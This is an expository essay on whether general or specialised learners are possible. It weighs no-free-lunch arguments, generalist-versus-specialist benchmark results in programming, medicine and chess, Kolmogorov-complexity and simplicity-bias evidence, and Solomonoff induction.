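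Superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) is a proposed alternative to general intelligence. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. The measure of progress is how fast a system acquires new skills. An advantage is that a system doesn't have to be good at everything at once, so it can devote all its resources to the task at hand.

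But comparing speeds also requires weighting the tasks. If one system learns chess in an hour and welding in ten, while another does the reverse, neither adapts faster overall until someone decides how much each skill counts. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the comparison to tasks with "utility", but they leave that word undefined and say the choice of definition is largely separate from their argument.

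### The theorem, finite energy and chess

Goldfeder and colleagues give three arguments for specialisation, based on the no-free-lunch theorem, the limits of finite energy, and human weakness at chess. They treat the first two as versions of one argument, but all three are independent and establish different conclusions.

The paper cites the theorem for the claim that no single algorithm works best for every problem. This is true, but it only rules out a system that is unbeaten on every task. A system could match a well-educated adult on every task that adults perform and still lose to some specialist on each of them. The paper also concludes, more carefully, that an algorithm succeeds by fitting its target problems. This is also true, but the theorem does not require those problems to be few or similar.

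The words "Or to frame it differently" introduce the energy argument. If a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the energy for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a finite set will do better on that set. This claim about resources does not follow from the theorem, which does not involve energy. In the earlier example with eight kinds of oatmeal bowl, a computer with unlimited energy would still mislabel half of the unseen kinds on average.

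The two arguments rely on conflicting assumptions. The energy argument assumes that devoting more energy to a task improves performance on it, but under the theorem's uniform average, no amount of extra computation improves predictions about unseen cases.

The energy argument also applies when there are only finitely many tasks. Consider a student with ten hours to prepare for exams in mathematics and physics, and suppose each hour spent on one subject is also worth s hours of work on the other. A specialist spends all ten hours on mathematics, while a generalist divides the time equally. The table shows how many effective hours of mathematics preparation each gets, along with the figure for a generalist who has twenty hours.

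| Value of s | Specialist, 10 hours | Generalist, 10 hours | Generalist, 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (the subjects interfere) | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 0 (no overlap) | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.8 (large overlap) | 10 | 9 | 18 |

With equal budgets, the specialist does better than the generalist whenever s is below 1, though the difference may be small. A generalist with a larger budget can outperform the specialist on the specialist's own subject. A system can even handle infinitely many tasks if they overlap enough. For example, a short multiplication routine works for infinitely many pairs of numbers.

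Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. It can also cause negative transfer, in which performance suffers because the tasks compete for a model's capacity. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as a success of specialisation, and they doubt that an AI that also folded laundry would predict protein structures as well as a specialist. They make an exception for a system that specialises internally, for instance by sending each query to a dedicated part of the model. This exception is large, because a single system with such parts could perform a very wide range of tasks.

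Carlsen has adapted to chess about as well as a human can, yet computers play far better, and Goldfeder and colleagues add that it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that beats him. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. This is evidence that human hardware limits how well people can do at some tasks, however much they practise. The argument doesn't depend on a theorem about all possible problems, because it needs only one task and one player better than any human.

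Whether losing to chess engines counts against human generality depends on the standard for success. Humans fail at chess if a general intelligence must come close to the best possible performance on every task. But most humans pass if it only has to learn a new game from a page of rules and play it sensibly, while a chess engine cannot play draughts at all.

### Computing a function and learning it

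The paper also answers Hassabis's point about Turing machines. It argues that it is far from obvious that brains are approximately Turing-complete (able to run any program), and that it wouldn't matter if they were, because humans with finite memory, time and attention handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

Even a system with a quadrillion bits of memory can learn only a tiny fraction of the functions that give a yes-or-no answer to every 1,000-bit input (roughly two lines of text). There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such inputs (about 10³⁰¹), and each possible set of answers is a different function, so the number of functions is 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The system has only 2 raised to the power 10¹⁵ possible states. Whatever it learns, it must end up in one of these states, so it can learn at most that many functions.

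However, every system that anyone could build covers practically none of the possible functions. This is true of a person, a chess engine and a thermostat, so we cannot use the fraction they cover to judge which is more general. The fraction also gives every function equal weight, as the averaging theorems do.

Hassabis's reply has a different weakness, because computing a function is not the same as learning it. A universal Turing machine can compute any computable function once someone gives it the right program, but a learner has to arrive at that program, or something equivalent, from examples. In the earlier example with 19 inputs and 19 labels, a lookup table with 19 entries can represent every possible function. After three observations, 16 entries are still blank, and the table will be completely correct only when someone has supplied all 19 answers. To do better, a learner needs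 an inductive bias. Data is therefore the most important condition in Hassabis's phrase "given enough time and memory (and data)".

No program can learn to predict every computable endless sequence of 0s and 1s, even with unlimited time, memory and data, although a universal machine can compute each one. Given any program that always predicts the next bit from the bits so far, we can construct a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. This sequence is computable because the program is, and the program gets every bit of it wrong.

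Hassabis's claim is true if the data can include instructions, since a teacher could give the learner the program that generates the sequence. But any laptop can follow instructions, which is a much weaker ability than learning from examples.

Chess illustrates the difference in practice. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a chess-trained version of Meta's Llama language model with an estimated Elo rating of 2630, grandmaster level. (A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about ten points for each one the opponent scores.) *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that a DeepMind network with only 270 million parameters reached 2895 in blitz games on the website Lichess without searching through future moves. Both are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Transformers can play excellent chess, as Hassabis's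 argument would suggest, but they play this well only after training that concentrates on chess.

Hassabis is right that the no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out general intelligence, because a general system need not be universal. But his appeal to Turing machines does not show how general a particular system is, because all machines that can run every program are equally general in that sense, whatever they have learned. A useful comparison has to consider what systems learn from realistic amounts of data, and the result depends on which tasks they face. Hassabis concedes this when he says that finite systems specialise around a target distribution.

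### Contests between generalists and specialists

Competitive programming, in which contestants write programs to solve difficult puzzles, is a good test of whether specialist systems always beat general ones, because the scoring is automatic. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compared OpenAI's general model o1, a specialist version called o1-ioi and the later general model o3.

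To build o1-ioi, OpenAI gave o1 further training on hard programming problems and designed a strategy for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The system generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, ran them on test inputs and grouped those that produced the same outputs. It then ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. For o3, OpenAI generated 1,024 candidates per problem and simply submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. The table gives ratings from simulated contests on the website Codeforces and scores on the 2024 IOI, where the maximum was 600 and a gold medal required about 360.

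| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not given |
| o1-ioi with its full strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

Specialising o1 for competitive programming raised its Codeforces rating by 541 points, but o3, the next general model, scored 510 points higher than the specialised version. OpenAI found that o3 had learned some of the specialist's hand-designed tactics on its own, such as writing a slow but reliable program to check a faster one. But o3 also had more reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the version tested on the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) was trained on more recent data. The comparison therefore shows that a newer general model can overtake an older specialist, but not that specialisation is useless when the starting model and budget are the same.

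*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) supports both halves of this conclusion. The team trained two of NVIDIA's general models on solutions to contest problems drawn from a collection of 22,000. On the 2025 IOI, the smaller model's average score with one attempt per problem rose from 130 to 291 out of 600. The trained model reached 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3, with a procedure that submits ten programs at a time and uses their scores to improve the next batch.

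The general model GLM-5.2 nevertheless did better on single attempts, scoring 66.0% of the available points against 50.7% for the larger of the two specialists. When Ficek and colleagues instead trained the larger model on solutions from GLM-5.2, it scored 59.4%, still below GLM-5.2.

They then tailored the larger model and its procedure to the 2026 IOI, where it scored 535.4 in an unofficial run that used up to 760 graphics processors at once. The best human scored 498.27. Five later runs with the standard procedure averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The tailored score falls within that range, so a single run cannot show that the final tailoring helped. The standard procedure was also designed for programming contests, so this comparison is between a more specialised procedure and a less specialised one.

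The distinction is harder to draw when someone adds a specialised procedure to a general model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached the gold standard on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) by using a purpose-built method to select among answers from the general model gpt-oss-120b.

Two comparisons of general models with the clinical tool OpenEvidence gave opposite results. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that the general models outperformed OpenEvidence. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports the figures from the version later published in *Nature Medicine*. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini scored 97.4% and OpenEvidence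 89.6%. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. The general models also did better on questions that physicians had asked in practice. One reviewer of the first version wrote in the journal's *Peer Review File* that fundamental flaws in the design undermined the study's conclusions.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 real questions without knowing which system wrote them. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points. The same difference was −1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. However, the questions came from OpenEvidence's users, the company ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed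 the evaluation.

Feng and colleagues suggest that the source of the questions may partly explain the conflict, since the earlier study took its physicians' questions from a hospital version of ChatGPT, and people may ask different tools different things. That cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence was also more accurate, by 14.1 points, when Feng and colleagues used a sample of HealthBench questions. The two studies also scored answers differently. In the earlier study, 12 reviewers graded answers to the physicians' questions one at a time against fixed criteria, whereas Feng and colleagues asked specialists in the relevant field which of two answers was better. If a task includes its scoring rule, the two studies used different tasks even where their questions overlapped.

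Comparing a specialist with the model it came from removes some of these complications. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), a test of how well models appraise medical research papers, found that medical models often did about as well as the general models they were built from, and sometimes worse. Results for MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, are more favourable to specialisation. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, it beat much larger general models on tasks with medical images and did only slightly worse than Gemma 3 on general tests. Its smallest version needed about 1/500 of the computation used by the most compute-intensive rival. This supports the energy argument when resources are tight, though the small loss on general tests suggests that the trade-off can be mild.

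Specialized engines still play chess far better than language models do. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* lists April 2026 computer-chess ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a test of more than 50 language models, rated o3 at only 758 on a low reasoning setting, although o3 had scored high enough for a gold medal on the 2024 IOI problems. The ratings come from different scales, but that doesn't explain such a large gap.

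Newer general models also struggle with chess puzzles. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, gave nine models 559 puzzles, along with the legal moves in each position. To solve a puzzle, a model had to find every move in the reference solution. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 55.4%, GPT-5.6 Luna 31.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 11.6%. Lesort and colleagues chose affordable models and mostly used low reasoning settings, so the strongest general models might do considerably better.

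The result of a contest between a generalist and a specialist depends partly on which tools count as part of each system. A general model that can run code could pass each chess position to Stockfish and play the move it returns. This is cheating if the task is to choose moves unaided, but if any available means are allowed, the model plays as well as the specialist, as does a person using Stockfish on a laptop. Hassabis's remark that humans invented chess raises the same issue, because humans also wrote the engines that beat them.

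## The view that real problems share enough structure for one learner to be general

Some machine-learning researchers think that real problems share structure because real data are highly regular, and that neural networks are well suited to regular data of many kinds. If so, a single learner could do well on most of the problems people meet, even if nobody had listed and weighted those problems first. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for this view in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They accept the theorems but call the theorems' assumptions "completely misaligned with the real world".

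### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs it. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

A counting argument shows how rare compressible strings are. Programs are themselves strings of bits. There are two programs of one bit, four of two bits and so on, so fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ programs have at most n − k bits. Each program outputs at most one string. If all 2ⁿ strings of n bits are equally likely, the chance that a string has a program at least k bits shorter than itself is therefore at most

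2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ / 2ⁿ = 2¹⁻ᵏ.

For any given string length, at most a fraction 2⁻¹⁹ of strings, or about 1 in 524,000, can be shortened by 20 bits or more. For a string of a million bits, saving 20 bits is a reduction of only 0.002%.

A list of labels is also a string, so a uniform average over all possible labelings is almost entirely an average over incompressible ones.

Researchers can show that real data have low complexity by compressing them, because any short program that outputs a string proves that the string's complexity is low. No general method can prove that a particular string has high complexity, since there might be a shorter program that nobody has found.

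### Compressing data and labels

Goldblum and colleagues first used ordinary file compression to reduce a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 MB and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 GB, including the decompression program in both cases. If all possible text datasets of the original size were equally likely, the chance of compressing the reviews this far would be less than 1 in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion. A wasteful file format could explain some of the saving, so they also shuffled the data and compressed them again. The shuffled data compressed only to 836.7 MB and 9.69 GB, so much of the saving came from the order of the data.

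These figures are about inputs, but the no-free-lunch theorems for learning are about their labels. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also used trained networks to compress labels. A network gives each possible label a probability, and arithmetic coding, a standard technique, can store a label of probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits.

For example, suppose 100,000 items have two equally common labels, so that a plain list of the labels takes 100,000 bits. A network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for 90,000 of the items and 0.1 for the other 10,000. Encoding the labels with these probabilities takes 0.152 bits per label for the first group and 3.32 for the second, or about 46,900 bits in total. Anyone decoding the labels also needs the network, so this saves space only if the network and its code fit into the remaining 53,100 bits, or about 6.6 KB.

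Most networks are far larger than that. Goldblum and colleagues used a method that adjusts only a few hundred or a few thousand numbers during training and generates all the network's weights from them. It also rounds these numbers to save space. The code took about 2.5 KB. They tried this on tables from the public repository OpenML, after giving every label the same number of items, and on the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For most of the tables and both image collections, the labels took far less space this way than in a plain list.

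They also proved that, with high probability, no classifier can fit uniformly random labels noticeably better than guessing unless its description is long relative to the number of labels. A large network can still memorize random labels, but memorizing doesn't compress them.

### Image networks applied to tables

The link between compression and learning is a bound on how much worse a network can do on new cases than on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

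true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is roughly the length of the compressed network in bits and n is the number of training examples. The bound assumes that training examples and new cases are independent draws from the same source.

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 8,000 bits (1 KB) has a true error at most 24 percentage points above its training error. If it compresses only to 80,000 bits, the margin is 74 points, which is useless when there are two labels. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of Goldblum's co-authors, reports a real example in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues used a bound of this kind to show, with at least 95% probability, that a network with millions of parameters misclassified at most 16.6% of CIFAR-10 images. Guessing among the ten classes would be wrong 90% of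 the time.

Goldblum and colleagues applied the same method to networks used far outside their intended domain. Convolutional networks are designed for images, in which neighbouring pixels are related and an object can appear anywhere. The team turned each row of a table into a small picture, with one pixel per feature, and trained convolutional networks to predict outcomes such as clicks and flight delays. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures have no special relation, but the networks still performed well, and the bounds accounted for most of their performance.

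This is the paper's best evidence that an inductive bias can be useful in a domain it wasn't designed for. But the experiment tested only whether image networks do well on tabular data, not whether a learner designed for such data would do better.

### Simple sequences from GPT-3 and GPT-2

Two further experiments used early language models, GPT-3 from 2020 and GPT-2 from 2019. For GPT-3, the team generated number sequences from short formulas containing the number 2, a term's position i, addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the size of the shortest formula that generates it. The probability GPT-3 assigned a sequence fell exponentially as complexity rose. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned simple sequences higher probabilities than much smaller versions did.

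GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so the team tested untrained copies of GPT-2 with random weights. Each copy generated a ten-symbol binary sequence. The team measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, so a constant sequence has complexity 1 and an alternating one has 2. Across a million copies, simple sequences were exponentially more common than complex ones. Untrained networks could also predict the next element of a simple sequence better than chance. By the no-free-lunch theorem, they must do correspondingly worse on other sequences.

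A test with sequences of length 100 shows the size of the effect more clearly. The table shows the average complexity of 100,000 sequences from each source. The average for coin tosses was 98.36.

| Version of GPT-2 | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

The difference between untrained networks and coin tosses is statistically very clear because the samples are so large, but it is only about 0.36, whereas training lowers the average by 37 to 52. The small difference could still reflect a strong preference for a few very simple sequences. For example, the average would fall by 0.36 if one sequence in 270 were constant and the rest resembled coin tosses, which almost never produce a constant sequence of this length. But a typical sequence from an untrained network is hardly simpler than a random one. Most of the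 preference for simplicity in this test comes from training on human text, so the test is weak evidence that the architecture itself suits real data.

### Choosing among 100 million models

People often take the theorems to mean that an expert must choose a suitable learner for each problem. Goldblum and colleagues reply that cross-validation can make this choice automatically at little cost. They imagine choosing among 100 million models by testing each on 20,000 held-back examples. According to them, the chosen model's error on new cases will exceed its error on the held-back examples by less than 3.4 percentage points, with probability above 99%. Their formula in fact gives a slightly better figure:

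√((ln 10⁸ + ln 100) / 40,000) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 points.

The margin is small because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models. With 10¹⁶ models, it would be only 3.2 points.

This is consistent with Wolpert's result about anti-cross-validation. The bound guarantees that held-back data give a good estimate of each model's error, but not that any of the models is good. If the labels were random, all 100 million models would probably score within a few points of chance, and choosing the best would gain almost nothing. The bound also requires new cases to come from the same source as the held-back ones, which they don't in Wolpert's example of cross-validation doing worse than chance.

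Goldblum and colleagues also built single learners by combining GoogLeNet, a small image network that does well on the small CIFAR collections, with either ViT-B/16 or Swin-B, larger networks that do better on the much larger ImageNet collection. Each combined learner takes a weighted mixture of its two networks' outputs and penalizes weight on the larger one, so it relies on the small network unless the larger one fits the data enough better to offset the penalty. The table gives accuracy in percent.

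| Learner | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Swin-B | 74.7 | 64.2 | 83.6 |
| GoogLeNet + ViT | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |
| GoogLeNet + Swin | 93.8 | 75.4 | 83.2 |

Each combination nearly matches the better of its two networks on all three datasets, except that GoogLeNet with ViT loses about three points on CIFAR-100. This supports the claim that one learner can handle both small and large datasets, but doesn't show that it can handle different domains, since all three datasets contain images.

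### Soft preferences for simplicity

Wilson generalizes the idea behind these combinations by distinguishing hard biases, which rule some functions out, from soft biases, which allow every function but prefer some to others. For example, a learner that can use only straight lines will never learn a curve. A learner that can use powers of x up to the 15th, with a penalty that grows with the power, will fit a straight line if the data lie on one and a curve if they don't. Wilson compared this learner with a second-order polynomial and an unpenalized 15th-order polynomial on three problems of differing complexity. The penalized learner did at least as well as both on every problem at every sample size.

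He argues that large neural networks work in a similar way. Adding parameters lets a network represent more functions, but larger networks can also take less memory than smaller ones after training and compression. He concludes that combining flexibility with a preference for compressible functions is a way to build a general-purpose learner.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues that networks have a built-in prior under which a function's probability is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so a uniform prior would give nearly all its probability to complex functions. The 2⁻ᴷ factor offsets this growth. The paper adds that too strong a preference for simplicity would make complex functions hard to find, and that simplicity is only one of many biases that networks probably have.

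### Compressible in different ways

The argument for a general learner is that real tasks are compressible and neural networks favour compressible functions, so one kind of network can do well across many domains. This applies to the learner, not to a trained system. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks separately on each dataset, so a network that had learned to predict flight delays could not also predict clicks.

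The premises are not enough for the conclusion, because two tasks can both be compressible and still require different biases. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 1,000. In one task, the label depends on whether the number is above 500, and in the other on whether it is even. A very short program can generate the labels for either task. Suppose also that a learner has seen the labels of all the numbers except one, and gives that one the label of the nearest number it has seen. It will almost always be right on the first task. On the second, it will always be wrong, because the neighbours of an even number are odd and vice versa.

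Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, found a similar mismatch in practice. Each unit in a neural network applies an activation function to its input, commonly ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Earlier work had traced much of neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions to ReLU. Teney and colleagues used an algorithm to design a new activation function for each of more than 20 datasets, and tested whether the resulting networks learned more complex functions and did better on unseen data.

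The new activation functions barely improved image classification, and some closely resembled a smooth version of ReLU that is already widely used. The team then had the networks predict the class number as a quantity from the same images. For a handwritten 7 from the MNIST dataset, for example, the network should output a value near 7. ReLU networks did worse at this, and the new activation functions clearly improved performance by helping the networks learn more complex functions. The labels are equally compressible in both tasks, so their compressibility cannot explain why ReLU suits one better than the other.

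Teney and colleagues also found that standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, which classify items through a series of yes-or-no questions, on 16 tabular datasets. Networks with custom activation functions closed the gap. The researchers suggest that small changes in a table, such as a different day of the week, can change the label abruptly, whereas similar images usually have the same label.

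These results are compatible with the success of image networks on tables, because a learner can do well in a domain without having the best bias for it. Defenders can also treat the search for an activation function as part of one larger learner, as they do with cross-validation. This answer works when the search includes a suitable bias and there are enough data to find it. But Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that standard networks, including transformers, use a limited amount of computation for each input. They therefore can't run many simple algorithms that would generalize well, so even a broad search over such networks would miss some simple patterns.

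### A theorem for uneven inputs

The textbook version of the worst-case theorem assumes a training sample that covers at most half of the possible inputs, and its proof treats the inputs as equally likely. Goldblum and colleagues, as well as Wilson, object that real inputs are not like this. In response, Suzuki and Wang (2025) ask in *Overfitting has a limitation* whether a similar theorem holds when some inputs are much more common than others.

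They measure unevenness with Rényi entropy, a family of quantities whose exponentials can be read as an effective number of inputs. If 1,000 inputs are equally likely, the effective number is 1,000. If one input has probability 0.9 and 100 others have probability 0.001 each, Shannon entropy, the best-known member of the family, gives an effective number of about 2.2. Another member, which depends only on how many inputs are possible, gives 101.

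Their theorem considers input distributions whose effective number of inputs is at most 2n₀, for any chosen n₀. For every learner that sees at most n₀ examples, there is such a distribution and a binary labelling on which the learner's expected error is at least 1/4. The proof picks 2n₀ inputs, makes them equally likely, gives the rest zero probability, and applies the original theorem. The worst-case distribution is therefore still uniform, but over a smaller set of inputs.

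Suzuki and Wang also prove that, with enough data relative to the effective number of inputs, training error is close to true error for any deterministic learner that ignores the order of its data, however large its model. With so much data, most new cases repeat ones the learner has already seen, so the result has little to do with a suitable inductive bias. Estimating the Rényi entropy of real data would take at least as much data as learning does, so they present their theory as a possible scenario for success, not an explanation of actual systems.

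The new theorem addresses an objection about inputs, but Goldblum and colleagues object mainly to the labels. The learner fails on some labelling, and they can reply that almost all labellings are incompressible and unlike real data. However, if the learner is a computer program, it fails on at least one compressible labelling. Another program could run the learner on every labelling of the 2n₀ inputs and print the first one on which the learner's expected error is at least 1/4. This program needs little more than the learner's code and the number n₀, so for large n₀ it is far shorter than the list of labels it prints. That labelling therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity relative to its length.

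The program would take an extremely long time to run, and defenders can reasonably doubt that any natural process produces labels this way. Their experiments also used compression that is quick to reverse. But if they reply this way, they can't attribute the learnability of real tasks to low Kolmogorov complexity, and they need a narrower claim about which simple patterns occur.

### Whether simplicity explains success

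In a 2017 experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave images random labels and found that standard networks could still fit the labels almost perfectly. When trained on the real labels, the same networks fitted those too and also did well on new images. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) ask what explains this success. They call it "benign interpolation" when a learner fits its training data perfectly and still generalizes well.

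Classical learning theory guarantees that training error is close to true error if the learner chooses from a limited enough class of functions, however complicated the individual functions are. This guarantee doesn't apply to networks that can fit random labels, because their class of functions is too rich. Wilson and others instead point to the simplicity of the particular function a network learns. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem they know of links the simplicity of individual functions to good generalization in a comparable way. In their view, calling the function simple makes a substantive assumption about the data look like a familiar principle of good method.

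The natural reply is that the compression bound is such a theorem, since it applies to an individual network and, as Wilson emphasizes, distinguishes real labels from random ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that the bound depends on a prior chosen in advance and is informative only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under that prior.

Suppose someone picks 1,024 functions before seeing any data and gives each a 10-bit code. With 20,000 examples, the bound guarantees with 99% probability that the true error of whichever function they choose is at most 1.7 percentage points above its training error. The guarantee is the same whether the functions are elegant formulas or tables of random digits, because it depends on having few short codes and assigning them in advance. But if the functions are random tables, almost certainly none of them will fit real data well.

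The bound therefore shows that a network with low training error and a short code will generalize, but it doesn't explain why real data allow networks to have both. Goldblum and colleagues don't claim to derive this from mathematics, since their first premise is an observation about real datasets. The objection weakens Wilson's claim that the success of deep learning is not mysterious more than it weakens the claim that one kind of network works in many domains.

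Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss the proposal that the world itself is simple, but doubt that it explains much, particularly if the evidence for it is the success of machine learning. They also discuss Batterman and Woodward's more local explanation, which attributes success on images to specific statistical patterns in natural images. If this explanation is right, success on images is a reason to expect success in other domains only if they have similar patterns.

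### Selection of datasets

The evidence that real tasks are compressible comes mostly from public datasets, which are not a random sample of problems. People usually collect a dataset because they expect the inputs to help predict the labels. They might record each flight's airline and departure time to predict delays, but they would have no reason to publish a table that pairs flights with coin tosses. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that collecting and organizing data can unintentionally introduce simple patterns.

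Selection also affects the networks. Teney and colleagues note that the vision tasks in their study are typical of those that guided the development of deep learning, and infer that researchers used trial and error to arrive at designs well suited to popular tasks. A good match between standard networks and standard datasets is partly a result of this process, so it is weaker evidence about problems that played no part in it.

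The experiment with image networks on tables partly addresses this second concern, because nobody designed those networks to predict clicks or flight delays. But it doesn't address the first, since the tables were public datasets too. Internet text is a better case for the defenders. Sterkenburg and colleagues grant that researchers do very little to construct such data beyond identifying it as language.

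Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that their observations may not hold for all datasets, and argue that it doesn't matter if a learner fails on problems that nobody wants to solve. This is a good defence of the learner's usefulness, but it limits "real problems" to those that people want to solve. The available datasets also overrepresent problems on which people expected to succeed. A learner that does well on these datasets is therefore general over a task distribution that human interests and expectations have shaped.

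## The view that a prior over all computable problems gives a neutral yardstick

One way to avoid relying on the datasets that people happen to collect is to include every problem that a computer program could generate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have equal weight, but a rule can give each some weight and give more to those with shorter programs. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a rule in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it mathematically rigorous a few years later. Defenders of the resulting universal prior hope it can serve as a standard for learners without anyone having to choose the tasks. This works only if the programming language used to measure a program's length makes little difference.

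### Weighting every program

Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s one bit at a time. Text, images and other data fit this format once encoded as bits. A predictor takes the bits so far and assigns a probability to each possible next bit.

We first choose a reference machine, the universal computer for which we measure program length. Each program is a string of bits that acts as a predictor, and no program is the beginning of another. A program of length L has weight 2⁻ᴸ, the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The weights sum to at most 1 because a series of tosses can begin with at most one program.

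A toy version with three programs shows how the weights produce predictions. Suppose the first three bits of the sequence are 1, 1, 1.

| Predictor | Program | Weight | Probability it gave to 1, 1, 1 | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Always 1 | 10 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Alternate, starting with 1 | 11 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The mixture of all three gives the data a probability of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. "Always 1" contributed four-fifths of this and the fair coin one-fifth, so these are their new weights. The mixture's probability that the fourth bit is 1 is therefore 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 9/10. Solomonoff induction does the same with every program the reference machine can run.

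### The regret bound

The standard score for such predictions is log loss. If a predictor gave probability p to the bit that occurred, its loss on that bit is log₂(1/p). The loss is close to 0 for a confident correct prediction, 1 bit for a fifty-fifty guess, and many bits for a confident mistake. The losses on a sequence x add up to log₂(1/P(x)), where P(x) is the probability the predictor gave to the whole sequence.

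In the toy example, "always 1" has no loss and the mixture has a loss of log₂(16/5), or about 1.68 bits. If the 1s continue, the mixture's loss approaches 2 bits but never exceeds it, because the mixture always gives the sequence a probability of at least 1/4.

The general argument is the same. Let M(x) be the probability that the universal prior gives to x, and let ν(x) be the probability from a rival predictor with a program of length L. M(x) is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is 2⁻ᴸ × ν(x), so M(x) is at least as large as that term. The regret, meaning how much more M loses than the rival, is therefore

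log₂(1/M(x)) − log₂(1/ν(x)) = log₂(ν(x)/M(x)) ≤ L.

Against a predictor with a 1,000-bit program, the total extra loss is at most 1,000 bits, however long the sequence. Over a million symbols, that is at most 0.001 bits per symbol, while guessing fifty-fifty every time gives a loss of 1 bit per symbol.

The bound holds for every sequence, even one an adversary chooses, and requires no task distribution. It is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because it only compares two predictors. If the sequence consists of coin tosses, both predictors will probably do badly.

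Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why this comparison is more attractive than a guarantee of success. The universal predictor is also guaranteed to converge to the right probabilities if a computable process generates the data, but this assumes that nature is computable. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not hampered "by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". The regret bound requires only the rival predictors to be computable, and people can plausibly use only computable ones.

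The bound is much less informative about short sequences. Over 1,000 symbols, it allows M's loss to exceed the same rival's by 1 bit per symbol, so M might do no better than coin tossing on a sequence the rival predicts perfectly.

It also applies only to log loss. Suppose we count wrong guesses instead, and the universal predictor always guesses the bit to which it assigns the higher probability. An adversary can construct a million-bit sequence on which every guess is wrong. Either "always 0" or "always 1" makes at most 500,000 mistakes on this sequence, at least 500,000 fewer than the universal predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally, because constructing it requires the universal prior itself.

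### A standard that no computer can meet

No program can calculate the universal predictor's probabilities. If one could, a short program could use them to generate a sequence by always choosing a symbol with a predicted probability of at most 1/2, as in the earlier argument that no program can learn every computable sequence. The universal predictor would then lose at least 1 bit per symbol, while another predictor using the short program would lose nothing, which would violate the regret bound. In practice, the calculation fails because some programs run forever without producing another bit, and no general method can identify them all.

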